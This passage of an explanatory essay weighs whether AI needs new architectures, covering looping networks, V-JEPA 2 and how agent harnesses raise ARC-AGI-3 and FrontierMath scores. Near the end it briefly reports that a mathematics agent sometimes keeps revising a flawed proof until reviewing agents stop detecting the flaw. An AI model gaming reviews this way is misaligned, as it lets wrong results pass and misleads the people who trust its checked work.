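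These results strongly suggest that current networks have some structure for coordinating information. They also weaken Sublime's complaint that different tasks need different kinds of AI, since the J-lens showed Sonnet 4.5 recognising a face in a picture, a bug in a program and the function of a protein. But pursuing a goal for a month requires much more than coordinating information for one answer. The experiments don't show that the workspace sets long-term goals or carries anything from one conversation to the next.

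The workspace can also carry out only a limited number of steps in one pass through the network. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the number 21 reached the top of the J-lens about 71% of the way through the network. The number 42 followed about 8 percentage points later, and the answer, 49, appeared only in the final layers. Because each layer runs once per token, the model can't finish a calculation with many more steps in a single pass. It then has to write out intermediate results, and each token it writes takes another pass.

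### Small networks that loop

A network can run the same layers repeatedly instead of generating more tokens. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which the company Sapient Intelligence published in 2025, does this with two linked parts inspired by the brain. A fast part takes several steps for every step of a slow part, which is supposed to plan. An outer loop then feeds the result back in so that the network can improve its answer.

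In *Less is More* (2025), Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung described the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces the two parts with a single two-layer network. The network alternates between updating its hidden working state and revising its answer.

| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 27 million | 7 million |
| ARC-AGI-1, developers' test on public puzzles | 40% | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's test on hidden puzzles | 32% | 40% |
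| ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize's test on hidden puzzles | 2% | 6% |

Both networks learned from ARC puzzles rather than internet text. The training data included many altered copies of the puzzles, made by rotating the grids or exchanging the colours. It also included the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not the answers to the test questions. This is allowed, but it means the networks adapted to each puzzle during training and couldn't solve a new one without more training.

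ARC Prize then tested which parts of HRM mattered. Replacing the fast and slow parts with an ordinary transformer of the same size changed the score by only about five percentage points. The outer loop mattered much more. Adding one round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled it. HRM still scored 31% when ARC Prize trained it only on the 400 puzzles of the test set, compared with 41% with the full training data, so most of the score came from learning those particular puzzles.

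Jolicoeur-Martineau found something similar with difficult Sudoku puzzles. TRM solved 87% with one network and 82% with two. HRM's brain-like hierarchy seems to have contributed little, while repeated revision helped a lot.

Looping reduces memory use more than it reduces arithmetic. TRM applies its 7 million weights a few hundred times per puzzle, so for each square of the grid it does roughly as many operations as an ordinary network with one to three billion weights. But at 16 bits each, its weights take up only 14 megabytes, which would fit in the 50-megabyte cache of an H100. The chip wouldn't have to keep fetching them from external memory, which could suit a robot well.

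Small looping networks are good evidence for the efficiency claim on narrow tasks. They provide little evidence about general intelligence, because TRM can't hold a conversation or write a program, and its ARC-AGI-2 score is low. Nobody knows whether looping would be as efficient in a network that had to store broad knowledge, since running the same 7 million weights more often doesn't let them store more facts.

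### Learning how the world responds

LeCun's design has also had some practical success. Its central component is a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract description of what will happen instead of every pixel. A robot about to push a cup needs to predict where the cup will end up, but not how the light will fall on the table.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in June 2025, was first trained on more than a million hours of video to predict hidden parts of each clip. Meta then used 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it how actions change a scene. To plan, the system predicts the results of many short sequences of movements and selects the sequence whose result is closest to a picture of the goal. It makes the first movement in that sequence, then plans again. It controlled robot arms in laboratories that had supplied none of its training data, and the arms picked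 up and placed unfamiliar objects with 65% to 80% success.

Planning each movement took 16 seconds, compared with about four minutes for a rival model that predicted full video, so the abstract predictions made planning about 15 times faster. Sixteen seconds is still far too slow to catch a falling glass, and a graphics card drawing 450 watts would use 7,200 joules in that time, as much as a brain uses in six minutes.

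These results don't show that a robot needs this design. Also in 2025, the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated π0.5, which adapts an ordinary image-and-language transformer to produce movements. Robots running it tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data, though they made many mistakes. Neither system comes near a person's skill in an unfamiliar kitchen, and no fair comparison yet shows which approach improves faster with more data.

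The designs are also becoming harder to tell apart. A language model that predicts what a command will do has a world model of some kind, though nobody built it as a separate module. Zador and colleagues object that it learned mainly from other people's records. More interaction could address that without a new architecture, at least for tasks that a simulator can reproduce well.

### Is the missing organisation a matter of cost?

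The possibility claim is hard to defend in theory for any ability that a computer program could have. In 1991, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a network with loops can carry out any calculation an ordinary computer can, given unlimited time and precision. A language model that writes down its steps and reads them back also works in a kind of loop, although real models can only work with a limited amount of text. A critic would have to argue that human intelligence involves something no computer can do, or that training will never find the right network.

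Training could fail to find it, but the evidence favours the efficiency claim. The transformer, the looping networks and V-JEPA 2 all use less computation or memory to do work that other networks can also do. No published result shows one design mastering a task on which another still scores zero however much its developers spend. Few laboratories could afford that experiment, so the lack of such a result is only weak evidence that no such task exists.

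However, inefficiency can become a limit in practice when a task has too few examples for today's networks to learn from. A better-organised network that could learn from those few examples could do a task that today's networks can't. This is the strongest form of the critics' argument. It depends on how many examples a network needs, which the ARC tests of HRM and TRM measure only for small puzzles.

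Lasting memory comes closest to a true limit, because a network with frozen weights can't store new experience in them. A new design could build that memory into the network. Developers can also provide memory through files and ordinary software, which already determine much of what an agent remembers and when it stops.

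## How much does software around the network add?

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another that let it keep its earlier reasoning. The higher-scoring run also cost less. Teams of agents have raised scores too, but they usually use far more computation than a single agent. In a study where a single agent got as much computation as a team, the team had no clear advantage.

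### What a harness does during a long task

A language model with fixed weights remembers nothing between calls except what the harness gives back to it. *MedicalHarness* (2026) defines a harness as three procedures. *C* selects what the model sees, *U* carries out its actions and updates the records, and *T* decides when to stop:

**context = C(state) → response = model(context) → new state = U(state, response) → stop if T(new state)**

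The state includes the history, files, plan and remaining budget. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small harness of this kind that lets a model play an ARC-AGI-3 game without knowing the rules. The harness gives the model about 30 lines of instructions and the current board, a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares. It also keeps a log of every earlier action, the plan behind it and the board that followed.

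The model can write and run programs and search this log, for example to find every action that changed the score. In one game, Anthropic's Fable 5 wrote a simulator based on the rules it had guessed. It replayed the recorded actions in the simulator, compared the predicted boards with the real ones and corrected a rule. The model then chooses up to 20 actions, and the harness carries them out, adds the results to the log and calls the model again. A similar harness, described in Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, also calls the model again if it doesn't submit its actions. In their tests, Fox and colleagues limited each game to 500 actions.

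PRO-LONG uses one agent, but other harnesses divide the work among several. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's system for research mathematics, in which a coordinating agent splits a question into parallel projects. One might search the literature while another writes code. Each project has its own coordinator, which can call more agents, and all the agents share files. An agent can't mark code as finished until the code passes its tests and a reviewing agent accepts it. If a coordinator can't satisfy the reviewers, it reports the problem and the system can ask the user for help.

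### The same model in two harnesses

An ARC-AGI-3 score isn't simply the share of levels a model completes. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model takes *a*:

**Level score = (h ÷ a)², up to a maximum of 1.15**

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit. Later levels count for more, and a game's total can't exceed 100%.

ARC Prize ran Astra on its semi-private games, which it doesn't publish, at six levels of reasoning effort (costs to the nearest $100):

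| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

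The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter version.

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the result is similar when the settings match. At maximum effort, the adapter raised the score by 36 points and cut the cost by a third. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra did better in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter. If energy use is proportional to token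 use, the adapter would roughly halve the energy for each solved game.

ARC Prize runs each test only once, which may be why the Standard score was lower at low effort than at none. Chance is much less likely to explain the gap between the harnesses, because all six adapter scores were above 96%.

ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models from different companies because they are all tested under the same conditions. It also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the Standard harness. The comparable figure for Astra is its Standard score of 62.7%.

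However, results with the adapter may be the fairer comparison with people, because ARC Prize's human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, though they had no scratch pad or code interpreter. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Not counting its training, it therefore learned these games from less experience than most people needed.

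### Keeping what the model has worked out

OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the model's reasoning and enabling compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It had also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's later runs of Astra support its explanation.

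To test memory separately from other tools, Fox and colleagues compared an ordinary coding agent, which could already write notes and run programs, with the same agent plus the full log. The log added an average of 18 points on the public games. With the log, GPT-5.5 scored 41.2%, which implies a score between 20% and 26% without it. In ARC Prize's plain harness, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.4%. The games and conditions differed, but ordinary coding tools seem to have helped at least as much as the log.

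More elaborate software added little beyond this. Another harness, WorldModeler, gives GPT-5.5 about 600 lines of instructions for building a simulator of each game, along with helper programs and two sub-agents. It scored 45.1%, slightly more than PRO-LONG, but used 5.8 times as many tokens. Giving PRO-LONG extra tools for writing notes also made little difference.

Strategies that people write for one game can fail completely on another. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Chollet, who created the ARC tests, would therefore exclude harnesses built for the benchmark but allow general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. These settings differ between companies, which may make comparisons less fair, but he accepts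 this as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and costs clearly.

### Higher scores from more computation

Other harnesses improve results by doing much more work on each problem. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that produces up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle. Three models, mainly GPT-5.2, produce the candidates by working from text, working from pictures of the grids or writing programs. Three more runs of GPT-5.2 then act as judges, reading the reasoning behind all the candidates and proposing answers. The system submits two of these answers, the number the test allows.

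In February 2026, ARC Prize announced that Land's system had scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 alone, with extra-high reasoning effort, scored 52.9% at $1.90. The system gained 20 points for about 20 times the price. Some of that money was probably wasted. In Land's own run on the public puzzles, 84% of the calls to GPT-5.2 failed, and he suspects the official run had similar problems.

In Land's public run, the system solved 128 of 167 test grids using judges to choose its answers. Submitting the two most common answers instead would have solved 120. In one case, 12 candidates gave one wrong answer and 8 gave another, but the judges found the only correct one. Judging was good value at 13% of the cost, but most of the system's advantage over a single model probably came from its many varied candidates.

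More structure sometimes made the system worse. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls the refinement loop, in which a program repeatedly improves an answer using feedback, the defining theme of 2025. But Land found that refining answers in stages narrowed the range of ideas. He also found that detailed instructions on how to reason hurt performance on the hardest puzzles, and he thinks this was because the model spent too much effort following them.

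Google's co-mathematician also did much better than its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Epoch AI's test, it solved 23 of 48 research-level problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, or 48%, while the base model alone scored 19%. The co-mathematician had up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, whereas Epoch AI's usual harness limits tokens. Zheng and colleagues say that their system probably cost more to run, but don't say how much more. It could also call Gemini Deep Think, a separate reasoning system, so the comparison doesn't hold the model completely fixed.

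At least some of the improvement came from better tools. On one of Google's own test problems, about geometric tilings, the co-mathematician turned the question into a logic puzzle that standard software could solve. The models on their own used only theory, which was much harder. On another problem, the co-mathematician looked up the exact statement of a theorem that the models had applied too loosely.

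### Better organisation or more attempts?

A higher score doesn't show whether a harness organises the work better or just gives the model more chances. Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of success, attempts are independent, and the system always recognises a correct answer. The chance that *n* attempts include at least one success is:

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

With *p* at 19%, at least one of three attempts would succeed 47% of the time, close to the co-mathematician's 48%. The real figure would probably be lower, because some problems are far harder than others and no checker is perfect. But without a test of repeated attempts, nobody can say how much the co-mathematician's organisation contributed.

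Researchers separate the two explanations by holding computation equal. They give the plain model the same total number of calls or tokens as the elaborate system, including those the system uses for planning, reviewing and abandoned work. The plain model can use them to make more attempts or to work longer on one.

The budget should also include any computation used to design the harness. In harness evolution, a program repeatedly tests and revises a harness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) sets out a comparison of this method with three others under the same budget: independent attempts, repeated revision of an answer, and a separately adapted harness for each task. The aim is to distinguish a harness that works better in general from a search that has only found answers to the test problems.

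*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) applied this control to a team of three agents with separate roles. Optimising a single agent raised the success rate by 9.7 percentage points, and optimising the team raised it by 11.2. Chance could easily produce this difference (p = 0.80). Even with two to three times as much computation, the team only tied the single agent at 73.9%. The paper tested one kind of team on one set of tasks, so it doesn't rule out a benefit for other teams or tasks.

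There is a theoretical reason why dividing a budget among agents may not help. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) assumes that an agent's advantage over random guessing grows in proportion to its computation raised to a power *β*. Suppose *n* agents share a budget *B* and vote independently, each doing only slightly better than chance. The reliability of the majority vote then depends on:

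**(B ÷ n)^β × √n = B^β × n^(½ − β)**

More agents help only if *β* is below one half, that is, if quadrupling one agent's computation less than doubles its advantage. Copies of a model often make the same mistakes, as Land's candidates did, which makes voting even less useful.

However, organisation can matter even when the budget is fixed. *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?* (2026) compared ways of spending a budget for improving a harness with four parts. Dividing it evenly gave a success rate of 65.7%, barely above the original 64.2%. Spending it all on the control part gave 72.4%, and spending only half as much there gave 76.1%. Both runs that concentrated on control beat the even split, but only the gain to 76.1% was statistically significant. The sizes of these gains are also unreliable, because more spending shouldn't make the harness worse.

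The best evidence that organisation helps comes from harnesses that raised scores while using less computation. Astra and Sol did better with far fewer tokens, which extra attempts can't explain. Extra attempts may partly explain the results of Schema, a harness in which models write each game's rules as a program. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with Schema, compared with 13.33% in the plain harness. But they reran games that scored below 80, using higher reasoning effort, and kept the better result. ARC Prize hasn't verified the score.

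### Newer models in plainer harnesses

A newer model can quickly overtake an older one that runs in an elaborate harness. Five months after ARC Prize announced Land's 72.9%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize tests models on that benchmark without an agent harness or tools. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, Opus 4.6 scored 39.0% with Arcgentica, a harness in which one agent directed four others. Astra scored much higher in the Standard harness, at 62.7%, though on different games.

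In mathematics, OpenAI reported 98% for Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, four months after the co-mathematician scored 48%. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between, so the scores aren't exactly comparable. OpenAI presents 98% as the model's score, but it also presents 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 that way, and that result depended on the adapter. Opus 5's result is therefore stronger evidence that a plain harness is enough.

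Training may explain part of this progress, because developers can teach a model to do what a harness once made it do. Step-by-step reasoning began as something users asked for in prompts, and developers later trained models to do it unprompted. *Harness-S* (2026) tested a related idea by training a 4-billion-weight model in several variants of its usual harness. The model then scored 56.9% in the original harness, compared with 49.0% after ordinary training. This took 18% more practice runs, but another method that used 41% more reached only 51.9%. Extra practice alone therefore probably doesn't explain the gain.

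The evidence from leading models is harder to interpret. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so the model may have trained on similar puzzles. On a private set of interactive puzzle games, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Opus 5 may have become better at a familiar kind of game rather than at organising its work in general.

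Better models haven't made harnesses unnecessary either. Strands Agents reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with a log and ordinary coding tools. The model's official score on the semi-private games is 30.16%. Strands Agents is promoting its own harness, and ARC Prize hasn't verified the result. But the harness is based on PRO-LONG, and Fox and colleagues also found large gains with several models.

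Training can make a model more dependent on its harness. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and compaction, so the models learn to rely on a harness that provides both. A model can learn what to remember, but it can't use memories that the harness has deleted.

Harnesses may also let smaller models do more work. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) presents a method for making agents 90% cheaper by automatically adapting the harness to a small model. But less capable models were harder to improve this way, and the method worked best when a leading model diagnosed the failures and proposed the changes. A good harness can therefore make up for some of the ability a model lacks, but only if the model is already fairly capable.

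### What is still missing

On tasks like these games, ordinary software can supply much of the organising layer that critics say is missing. The software stores the history, runs programs and enforces limits, while the model decides what to look up and what to do next. Astra planned well without a purpose-built planning module. In the Standard harness, it invented a compact notation for objects, rules and unfinished plans. When ARC Prize gave it coding tools in PRO-LONG, it wrote a maze solver and later added programs for combat and moving guards.

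This is good evidence against the claim that better chips and models are useless without a new architecture. It is weaker evidence about general intelligence, because these games have fixed rules and clear goals. ARC Prize says the results don't show that Astra has reached general intelligence.

Software can also carry some experience from one attempt to the next. In NetHack, a dungeon game that ends when the character dies, Fox and colleagues let agents keep their log through five successive games. PRO-LONG's best score rose from 25.7% in a single game to 40.8% in a series, and its scores were up to 2.2 times those of the same agent without the log. But all five games used the same random seed, so the agent may have benefited from remembering a particular dungeon. Its weights didn't change, so it gained no lasting skill.

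Checking is another weakness, because reviewing agents often share the abilities and blind spots of the agents they review. Zheng and colleagues found that an agent that can't fix a flawed proof sometimes keeps revising it until the reviewers no longer detect the flaw. They say this is fairly rare, but it means a result can pass every review and still be wrong.

One of the co-mathematician's successes still depended on human judgement. The mathematician M. Lackenby gave it an open problem in group theory, and it produced a proof that a reviewer in its harness correctly rejected. The harness kept the failed attempt, and Lackenby saw that the strategy was clever and that he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof.
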